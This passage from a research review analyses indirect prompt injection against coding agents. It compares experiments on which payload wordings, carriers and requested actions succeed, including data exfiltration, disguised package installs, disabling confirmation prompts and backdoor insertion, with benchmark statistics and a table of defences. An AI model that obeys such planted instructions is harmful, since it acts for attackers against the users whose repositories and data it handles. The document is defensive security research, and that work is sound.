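| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b in qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions required the same comment in the same place, but the conditional version started with "if" and the prohibition with "never". The models followed the conditional version less often than either kind of direct order in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its action meets the condition. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the prohibition, arguably the most forceful of the four,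 least often.

Giving a reason had no consistent effect. It made no difference on Claude Opus 5, lowered compliance by more than 20 points on Claude Sonnet 5, and tripled it on gpt-oss-120b. This may help explain why a justification did not help in Liu and colleagues' test, although their attack could have failed for other reasons.

Tsuchida and colleagues tested each style with a single sentence, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences rather than their styles. They also ran the two open-weight models in a different harness from the Claude models, so it is impossible to tell whether the low rates for the open-weight models come from the models or the harness. Still, the experiment shows that wording can change how often an agent follows an instruction when there is no attack to detect, so an injection that fails on one model may have failed because of its grammar.

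### Whether obeying means dropping the user's task

In 2026 Fisher, an independent researcher, posted tests prompted by the role probes of Ye and colleagues. Over three days he made just over 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In the basic test, a user asks for the weather in Boston, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool's result contains an instruction to print a meaningless test phrase.

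One version of the instruction calmly asked the model to include the phrase somewhere in its answer, and it worked in 85 of 96 trials. Another forcefully told the model to give the phrase as its entire answer, and it worked in 37 of 96. The results seemed to show that calm instructions get past models that have learned to resist forceful ones.

Fisher noticed that the two versions differed in what they asked for as well as in tone. A model can add a phrase and still report the weather, but replacing its whole answer means abandoning the user's question. He therefore wrote a third version that asked for the replacement in the same calm tone. It worked in 33 of 96 trials.

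| | Add the phrase to the answer | Replace the answer with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 85 of 96 (88.5%) | 33 of 96 (34.4%) |
| Forceful | no result given | 37 of 96 (38.5%) |

The original 50-point gap can now be split into the effects of demand and tone. Changing the demand from adding to replacing, while keeping the tone calm, lowers the success rate by 54.2 points. Changing the tone from calm to forceful, while still demanding replacement, raises it by 4.2 points. On these figures, the demand accounts for all of the gap, and a forceful tone, if it has any effect, slightly raises the success rate, contrary to what Fisher first supposed.

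The contrast was clearest in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which added the phrase in all six trials and never replaced its answer, whether the instruction was calm or forceful.

The empty cell in the table limits the conclusion about tone. In Fisher's comparison, forceful wording made little difference when the model had to give up the user's task, but it might matter more when the model can obey without giving up that task. With 96 trials in each group, the 4.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the true margin is wider because trials on the same model tend to have similar outcomes. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the effect of the demand.

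Another problem is that a model may recognise the test phrase as part of a test. Fisher read the reasoning of one large Qwen model and found that it identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials but still obeyed 39 times, sometimes because it concluded that the tester wanted to see the phrase. This could exaggerate the advantage of adding over replacing, because a model that is unsure what the tester wants can add the phrase and still answer the question.

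Fisher's first scoring program also counted some refusals as successful attacks, because it counted any response that contained the phrase, even if the model quoted it while explaining that it would not comply. He had saved every response, so he could score them again. The tests are still limited, with one author, six trials per model in each condition, and no coding tasks.

The wording experiments suggest why the payloads in AIShellJack did so well. Each payload was an instruction to run an extra command alongside the refactoring, so the agent could obey the attacker and still finish the user's job. *No More, No Less* (2026), which tested agents that work in a terminal, also found that agents that completed the user's task could carry out unrelated directives they met along the way. A developer therefore can't conclude from working code that the agent ignored other instructions it read.

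### Whether the text mentions harm or rule-breaking

Because printing a phrase is harmless, Fisher also built a test with a harmful action. The model played a customer support agent with a tool for issuing refunds, and its system prompt allowed refunds only when a customer's ticket justified one. Fisher injected a request for a $500 refund into the ticket. Fisher tested three versions of the injected text on each of sixteen models, and the totals imply three trials per model for each version.

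| Version of the request | Refunds issued |
|---|---|
| Polite aside | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |
| Calm note | 24 of 48 (50.0%) |
| Forceful text that openly set the refund policy aside | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

All three versions were meant to get the same refund, so a difference in demand can't explain these results. Fisher argues that the forceful text did worse than the calm note because it was explicit about breaking the rules, not because of its tone. In his view, this gave the models an easy reason to refuse.

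That reading is plausible, especially after the weather test, but the refund test doesn't establish it, because the forceful text differed from the calm note both in tone and in mentioning the policy. A forceful request that didn't mention the policy would have separated the two effects. The polite aside almost always failed, but its deference may not be the reason. Fisher describes the calm note as a system note, so it may have done better because it seemed to come from someone with authority.

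A hidden instruction can be worded harmlessly and still call for an action that looks harmful. None of Liu and colleagues' payloads contained hostile language, yet Cursor in automatic mode carried out only 55.6% of those for sending data out, compared with 91.1% of those for exploring the machine. Exploring a machine is a normal part of software work, while sending files elsewhere usually isn't. Some of the gap could also come from difficulty, since sending data out often takes more steps.

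Kao and colleagues found a sharper contrast between two actions with almost the same effect. When the payload was in the README itself, their agent uploaded a private file through an application in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. Refusals rose substantially for requests that involved communicating with other people. Seven trials is very few, but the agent seems to have treated email as risky but not the upload, which carried the same risk. Whether a model treats a request as openly harmful can thus depend on the tool involved, and developers may well have trained different models to be cautious with different tools.

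An attack can be labeled "obvious" because of its action even when its wording is subtle. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with malicious additions to skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They call an injection obvious if an agent should never carry it out. One of their obvious injections would lock the user's documents and delete the originals, as ransomware does, but its text describes this as a way to keep data safe. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on frontier models, and the agents often carried out extremely harmful instructions of this kind.

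### How well the request fits the task

Schmotz and colleagues contrast obvious injections with ones they call contextual. In one example, a skill for editing presentations includes an instruction for the agent to back up every changed file to a central server. An organisation might want this, or the server might belong to an attacker, and a reader can't tell which from the instruction alone.

To score such cases, Schmotz and colleagues kept the injected text the same and changed the system prompt, which authorised the action, forbade it, or gave no rule. An agent that makes the backup is right if the action was authorised and wrong if it was forbidden. They accept that the verdict is unclear when there is no rule, because penalising the agent heavily would reward it for refusing ordinary work.

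Fit also depends on where the payload is placed. Schmotz and colleagues ran each obvious injection five times, varying the skill, the insertion line, and the user's task. For most of the models tested, more than half of the injections worked at least once. Some of those successes came from the extra attempts, so the figure doesn't show how much the surroundings contributed.

Another way to make a request fit is to present it as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task. In one example from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents (2025)*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was collecting negative restaurant reviews when it encountered an injected announcement that looked like a site policy. It concluded that the policy was blocking the rest of the page and accepted the terms. The same model resisted an injection with a different framing on a related task.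 DeepSeek-R1, looking for a deadline in an email, reasoned that an injected button was a way to reveal the hidden content. These are single recorded runs on simulated websites, so they illustrate how a model's reasoning can lead it to obey an injection, but not how often this happens.

At the subtle extreme, a payload can contain no instruction at all. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built test cases in which the injected text is a value of exactly the type the agent is looking for. For example, if a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text and the agent takes the name of one from a forum post, an attacker who controls the post only has to supply a different name. The agent then does what the user asked, but with the wrong package. This is not strictly prompt injection, since the model never mistakes the text for a command,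 but a defence that teaches models to ignore commands in outside text would not prevent it.

A hidden instruction does not have to be relevant to the user's task to work, since the terminal agents in *No More, No Less* carried out directives unrelated to the user's goal. It is harder to tell whether relevance helps, and by how much, because none of these experiments varied it while holding the action, tone and carrier constant. The case that it helps rests mostly on the reasonable argument that a model has less reason to object to a request that looks like part of the job.

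### Whether a person can see it

Kao and colleagues also gave their altered READMEs to 15 participants, recruited from a European university and all familiar with such files. Each participant reviewed three and marked any sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. None identified the injected instructions as suspicious. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews, no comment suggested anything abnormal, and in another 40% the reader complained only about grammar or phrasing. A few said they vaguely sensed something inappropriate but didn't find the injection.

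To imitate ordinary reading, the researchers didn't tell the participants to look for attacks. A security reviewer who knew what to look for would probably do better. But the payloads were in plain view, with no invisible characters or text coloured to match the background.

After their first comparison of wordings, Kao and colleagues used direct commands in their experiments because these had worked best on the agent. The readers therefore probably missed the same kind of command that was most effective on the agent. A README consists largely of commands to run, so a direct command there can be highly effective on a model without standing out to a person. How easily people notice a payload affects how long it survives in a public project and whether a developer stops the agent in time.

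### Misleading comments in code that a model is checking

Some researchers have studied the related question of whether comments can persuade a model that dangerous code is safe. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) found no statistically significant effect across eight models and 9,366 trials. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports effects that differed in size and direction between models.

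These results carry over only partly to coding agents. A model can check a misleading comment against the code beside it, but it can't check a request to run a command this way, because the request doesn't describe the code. A model that recognizes false reassurances while reviewing a program might therefore still obey an instruction it finds while working on one.

### Which claims about subtlety hold up

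Little evidence supports the idea that polite or indirect wording gets past a model's defences. Soft wording did badly in the memory, README and refund tests, possibly because the models didn't treat it as a request that needed an answer. Forceful wording doesn't seem to help much either, once the request is explicit. The AIShellJack result looks like an exception, but its priority framing also told the agent what to do first, which may have mattered more than the forceful wording.

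The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a clear request succeeds more often if it leaves the user's task intact and doesn't mention that it breaks a rule. Support for the first condition comes mainly from Fisher's weather test, where the effect was very large but the requested action was harmless. Support for the second comes mainly from his refund test, where the tone also changed. No controlled test on coding agents has yet examined either condition.

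Such a test would be simple to design. The text has four properties besides its visibility to people, and giving each two settings produces 16 versions of a payload. Running each version 30 times would take 480 trials per model, far fewer than Fisher ran in total, and could show whether the force of the wording matters more for some kinds of request than for others.

The answer would probably still differ from model to model. When Tsuchida and colleagues wrote their harmless rule as a direct order, Claude Opus 5 followed it 6 points more often than Claude Sonnet 5. When they wrote it as a prohibition, the gap was 53 points. A tester who compares two models with a single payload could therefore find them nearly equal or far apart, depending on the payload's wording.

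## Comparisons between models facing the same attacks

Testing models against thousands of payloads from many attackers keeps a comparison from depending on a single payload. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, tested 13 models this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

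### The Gray Swan competition

The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the model called tools for jobs such as shopping or health care, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario opened partway through a conversation and left one gap for the participant to fill in a file, tool result or web page. For the coding scenarios, the organisers copied real open-source projects and put the gap where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a comment or a pull request description.

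Participants could read the conversation up to that point, knew which action to trigger, and saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. In one coding scenario, the goal was to make an agent insert a backdoor while it was supposed to be fixing a bug. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the action and its final reply kept the user from noticing. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

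The check on the reply widens the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. If only actions counted, attacks would have succeeded about eight times as often against Gemini as against Opus, instead of seventeen times.

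Attackers succeeded least often in coding, in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 3.13% in computer use and 4.82% in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because their coding conversations, which came from real agent sessions, looked more like the material in the models' safety training. They didn't test this, and the settings also differed in the actions they called for. The mix of settings also affects how the models rank. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in computer use, where 16.2% of attempts against it succeeded, while DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B never faced those scenarios because they can't read images.

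Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, since real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the agent's tools. Real attackers do know less, but the rates are averages over everyone's attempts, including weak ones. The 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity, and a skilled attacker who kept working on one model could well exceed the average.

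Attackers also tried some models more than others, with 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Opus 4.5. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, because most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. Participants saw the models under random false names, so a model's reputation couldn't affect their choice. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked vendors to turn off their filters. The results therefore describe models without vendor filters, and mostly without the extended reasoning that many users of coding agents would choose.

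### Attacks carried from one model to another

During the competition, the attacks varied from model to model. To compare the models on the same attacks, the researchers took 2,679 successful ones, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The share that succeeded was 2.5% against Opus 4.5, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL. These rates are far higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

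Success depended heavily on where an attack came from.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks in the set | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeat on the same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

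Selection alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance. An attack that beats the most resistant model must then be strong, so it will usually beat the others too. Many of the attacks that beat a weak model, however, are barely strong enough to do so. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The results in the table are consistent with that idea but could be explained without it.

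A single scale of strength is probably too simple to describe the differences between models, though. Attacks that imitated a model's reasoning did well against every group of models. Attacks that forged the boundaries between parts of a conversation were among the most effective against GPT and Claude models, but the open-weight models were more susceptible to other approaches. Models from many developers still share some weaknesses. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

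All 276 attempts to use attacks developed on Qwen against Opus failed, but this is little evidence that Opus is safe. The true success rate of these attacks could still be about 1%. More importantly, people who attacked Opus directly in the main competition succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A company that tested Opus only with attacks developed on Qwen would have found none of those weaknesses.

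Each model's total also depends on where the attacks came from. Of the attacks in the set, 344 first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus, and each model's score includes the attacks that first succeeded against it. Opus's 2.5% amounts to about 67 successful attacks. At least half of its own 44 worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67.

### Why a successful attack may fail the second time

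Many attacks that had worked against a model failed when the researchers repeated them, even though neither the attack nor the model had changed. At least half of the reruns succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, about as often as against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of weighted options, so the same input can lead to different actions. The set contained only attacks that had succeeded once, and some of them had been lucky. If p is an attack's chance of working on any one try, and p varies from attack to attack, then the expected success rate when the winners run again is

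rerun rate = E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the attacks that people tried. Suppose that one attack in ten works half the time and the others work 1% of the time. About 5.9% of first tries then succeed, and 43% of those successes would succeed again. The rerun rate is much higher than 5.9%, because most of the winners are strong attacks, but it can't exceed the 50% that the strong attacks themselves achieve.

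The test set-up also added some randomness. In some scenarios, a language model simulated the tools, so the agent might not have received the same results twice. The language model that scored the replies could pass a borderline reply once and fail it the next time.

The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on 44% to 81% of tries on other models, which is about the success rate expected from rerunning successful attacks on the same model. These attacks therefore seem to have lost little effectiveness on other models. Because a successful attack can fail when rerun even on the same model, one failed run is weak evidence that an attack doesn't transfer, and Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once on each model.

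### Capability, developer and training

Greater capability could help a model spot an attack, or help it carry one out. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success across 13 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31, which would account for about a tenth of the variation between models. The p-value was 0.3, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up in about three out of ten samples even if there were no link. The data are also compatible with a moderately strong link, because with so few models a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance.

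The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Success rates against the three Claude models were between 0.5% and 1.3%. The more capable Claude models were more resistant, as was the more capable of Amazon's two Nova models.

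Nobody has measured how much of the remaining variation model family explains, and it can't be estimated from these data. The 13 models came from nine developers, six of which had only one model in the comparison, so for most developers the effect of the family can't be separated from that of the individual model. Results can also change quickly within a family. Of the transferred attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against its predecessor, so "family" is best read as shorthand for the developer's training methods at the time.

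Training a model specifically to resist injection doesn't guarantee it a high rank. Meta's SecAlign 70B had such training, but 217 of the attacks in the set succeeded against it. No more than nine of these came from any one scenario, so people must have beaten the model in at least 25 scenarios.

### Where the payload sits

CodeIPI, the set of bug-fixing tasks from Inspect Evals, is much smaller than the competition but covers only code. It tests every model on the same 35 payloads, spread over four carriers. In the April 2026 results, the models resisted the following numbers of payloads.

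| Carrier | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 10 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Issue text | 10 | 5 | 8, plus 1 flagged | 8 | 9 |
| README | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Configuration file | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 24 | 31 | 30 | 34 |

The most striking result is the rise in resistance to attacks in code comments, from 40% for Sonnet 4 to 90% for Sonnet 4.6, but it rests on ten cases per model. If the two models were equally resistant, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. It is also the largest of four differences, which makes it more likely to be partly due to luck. Over all 35 payloads, Sonnet 4.6 resisted seven more than Sonnet 4, and chance would produce a gap of that size about 8% of the time. An improvement is likely, and the newer GPT model also did better than the older one, but the size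 of the change on any one carrier is very uncertain.

The location of the hidden instructions mattered most for Sonnet 4, which resisted every payload in a README but only four of the ten in code comments. Inspect Evals suggests that an agent has to read comments and issues closely to fix the bug, which makes instructions there harder to ignore. The agent may also never have opened some of the READMEs, which the test would count as resistance. Some of GPT-4o's resistance may reflect a lack of skill, since it completed only 73.3% of the bug fixes, while both Claude models completed them all.

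Despite the test's warning prompt, a model pointed out the attack in only one of the 140 injected cases, which the table lists as flagged by Sonnet 4.6. A developer would seldom have learned that a repository contained a payload, even when the agent resisted it. Five days after these results, Inspect Evals corrected the scorer for stolen data so that it also checked the results of tool calls. Fifteen of the 35 payloads tried to steal data, so the earlier scorer may have missed some leaks and made the models look more resistant than they were.

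### What the payload asks for

In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with malicious GitHub issues. They rewrote six real issues from two Python projects into 696 versions, using four kinds of harmful request, six carriers and various changes in presentation. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports six combinations of product and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents carried out the harmful request in 2,776 runs (66.5%).

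Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) reports bypass rates of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. The differences come from the models that each product ran, so a ranking of the products by these rates would reflect their mix of models. Cursor's rate was 84.8% with GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same as Claude Code's with that model. GPT-5.4's rate was 73.6%. The two GPT models average 79.2%, which is Codex Desktop's rate, and all three models average 66.5%, which is Cursor's.

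The agreement is closer than one would expect from independent trials. With 696 runs per combination, chance alone would usually separate two identical agents by a percentage point or more. Perhaps the model, the request and the carrier together nearly determined the outcome. Other results also suggest this. Vaughan (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *IssueTrojanBench*, reports that translating the payload, changing its capitalization or shrinking its font made no difference, and that the ordinary text carriers all had a success rate of 72.2%.

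The kind of request mattered far more. Vaughan reports these rates across all the models:

| Harmful request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised software package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings so that it stops asking for confirmation | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that can run later | 59.8% |
| Start an excessive number of processes | 24.9% |

Installing packages is ordinary work for a developer, and even Sonnet 4.6 did it in most of the runs where it was instructed to. Singh and colleagues describe that model as more selective than the GPT models because it blocked high-impact actions. How two models compare can therefore depend on the harm the tester chooses. Testing only package installations would have shown little difference between the models, while testing riskier actions would have shown a wide gap.

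Image alternative text, the description a browser shows when a picture doesn't load, stood out as a carrier because its payloads succeeded in only 16.7% of runs. Hyrax attributes this to Sonnet 4.6, which sometimes treated such text as having little authority. That can't be the whole explanation, because four of the six combinations used GPT models. Even if Sonnet had blocked every such payload, the GPT models would have obeyed only about a quarter of those they received, far below their usual rate.

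In all 1,400 runs where the attack failed, the model itself stopped it, according to Vaughan. The model explicitly refused the request in 1,160 runs and treated the source as untrustworthy in the other 240. The surrounding software blocked nothing, but the products were running autonomously, without approval prompts.

Promptfoo warns against reading the results as a ranking of vendors, since 696 versions of six issues are much less varied than 696 separate issues, and every run used the same developer prompt. A different prompt might have changed the results considerably. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports how often attacks planted in a repository worked for different user requests. The figures below are for the basic wording of each request, and the percentages suggest roughly 40 attempts per figure.

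| User's request | GPT-5.4 in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

With the payload in a test file, Codex running GPT-5.4 obeyed it in about half of the attempts when the user asked for a test run, but in only one of twenty when the user asked for a bug fix. The ranking of models also changed with the task. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the first two tasks and worse on the third, although the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Unlike in the test by Singh and colleagues, the product also mattered. When asked to run tests, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode was about as resistant as Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and more than four times as resistant as GPT-5.4 in Codex.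 If the comparison had included only Codex and Claude Code, the whole difference might have seemed to come from the models.

Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 41.1% of the malicious issues, about 11% of CodeIPI's payloads, and between 2.6% and 12.5% of the attacks in this last table. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a test collection that would make such differences easier to trace. Each entry includes a complete working repository, a realistic task, and a record of the harness, the carrier and how the payload was concealed.

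### One attempt and fifteen

Real attackers can often try more than once, for example by opening several issues on the same project. In July 2026, Anthropic published figures for one attempt and for fifteen attempts in the system card that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 5. The test used 28 new scenarios from Gray Swan's competition series and 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models. All the models used extended reasoning.

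| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | 43.9% |

(Empty cells are figures that the card's text doesn't give.)

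If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had the same 3.1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured figure was only 20.0%. Differences in difficulty between scenarios can account for the gap. An attacker needs only one success per scenario, so further successes in an easy scenario don't raise the figure, while all fifteen attempts may fail in a very hard one. The chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This curve flattens as p rises, so its average across scenarios is lower than its value at the average p.

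The table below compares three invented sets of scenarios that all agree with Sol's rate for one attempt.

| How difficulty is spread | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario gives way 3.1% of the time | 3.1% | 38% | 96% |
| 22% of scenarios give way 14% of the time, the rest never | 3.1% | 20% | 22% |
| 12.5% give way 20% of the time, 30% give way 2% of the time, the rest never | 3.1% | 20% | 39% |

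The last two match both published figures but diverge afterwards. In one, an attacker who has failed fifteen times has little to gain from trying again, while in the other, continuing to try nearly doubles the chance of success. A developer therefore can't infer from the success rate over fifteen attempts how often a more patient attacker would succeed.

Differences in difficulty between scenarios affect how often repeated attempts succeed. If only the attacks varied, and each attempt used a new one chosen at random, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. A lower figure means that something stays the same between attempts, such as the scenario, or the attack itself if the attacker repeats it.

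In Anthropic's coding test, attacks succeeded more often in some scenarios than in others. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with reasoning, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, but it never succeeded in 17 of them. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if every attempt had had the same chance.

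An older result shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% within ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, and 99% within 100, which is far too high.

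The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models seem. GPT-5.6 Sol was about fifteen times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on the first attempt and ten times as vulnerable within fifteen attempts. With unlimited attempts, the ratio would depend only on how many scenarios an attack could ever succeed in against each model.

### How far the newest rankings agree

The same system card contains two more tests, and the Claude models change places between them.

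| Model, with reasoning | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding, share of attempts | Browser use, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |

All these figures are for models without additional safeguards. Opus 5 is the most resistant to the Gray Swan attacks, while Sonnet 5 is the most resistant in coding and browser use. The three newest models differ little in coding. In browser use, Sonnet 5 is much more resistant than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 does better against the Gray Swan attacks. These models share a developer, so knowing who developed a model isn't enough to predict its rank on a particular kind of task.

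Reasoning has no consistent effect either, which matters because the competition mostly tested models with reasoning turned off. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts with reasoning and 17.44% without. In browser use, they succeeded more often with reasoning (31.5%) than without (17.8%). Dziemian and colleagues had found a modest benefit for Kimi K2, against which 30% of the transferred attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without.

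Part of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 in the coding figures may also reflect attacks that didn't suit the new model. Anthropic optimised the automated attacker against an earlier set of models before using it on the new ones, and in Gray Swan's data, attacks developed on weaker models did poorly against stronger ones. Older perfect scores call for similar caution. VentureBeat reported that no attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface.

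A company that compares its own models with competitors' models could bias the result. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included extra filters that its own models lacked. Such filters would tend to favour the competitors. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the direct comparison because participants had developed attacks against that model in the competition that supplied the test. However, Anthropic also chose which attacks to include, which could have favoured its own models.

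*LivePI* (2026), a test from outside the large developers, broadly supports the low rates for Claude but ranks the other models differently. It covers several routes into an agent, including group chats and GitHub. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT models were clearly more resistant than the open-weight models in Gray Swan's competition, but on LivePI, Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate than GPT-5.3-Codex. Differences in the model versions, the attacks or both may explain this. LivePI's tests on GitHub packages use malicious code that runs when the agent loads it, which can succeed without the model obeying any instruction.

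The sharpest disagreement is over three OpenAI models, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests rank in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own indirect prompt-injection tests, published in August 2026, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. In Anthropic's test, the success rate within fifteen attempts was lowest on Sol, at 20.0%, and highest on Luna, at 43.9%. Part of the difference could come from the number of attempts, because repeated attacks eventually succeed in more scenarios against a model whose failures are spread over many scenarios than against one whose failures are concentrated in a few. The two companies also used different attacks and environments.

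*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on those models' system card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection. In Anthropic's table, Opus 5 is more resistant than Opus 4.8 on every kind of task, by factors of roughly three to thirteen. The evidence that newer models are more resistant is stronger than the evidence for any exact order among them.

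## Tests of one model in different products and under different safeguards

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 exclude the effect of additional safeguards, so they don't predict how often an attack will work in a finished product. To measure a product's effect on that rate, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the software and safeguards around it.

### Where each safeguard acts

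*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes several levels of protection in OpenClaw, an agent that can run on models from different providers. The model may refuse to write a dangerous command, permission policies on the tools may block it, and another layer checks for risky patterns and asks a person to approve the operation. Switching to another provider's model changes how often the model refuses but leaves the policies and approval rules the same.

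The table lists the main safeguards, the step towards a successful attack that each one interrupts, and what it costs in ordinary work.

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | Taking the payload as an instruction, or being willing to follow it | The model may also ignore a project's legitimate rules |
| Marking of untrusted text | Taking the payload as an instruction | The model may neglect useful directions in a README or error message |
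| Input filter | Reading the payload | False alarms withhold files that the agent needs |
| Action classifier | Getting permission for the action | Extra delay, and false alarms that stop legitimate commands |
| Approval prompt | Getting permission | The developer's time and attention |
| Command allowlist | Getting permission | Work stops whenever the agent needs an unlisted command |
| Sandbox | Reaching files or programs outside a set area | Builds that depend on the rest of the machine fail |
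| Network limit | Sending data out or fetching malicious code | Package downloads and tests of online services fail |

A warning is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows it. In OpenAI's early experiments, such warnings protected a model much less than training did. Marking has the same weakness because the model may ignore the label.

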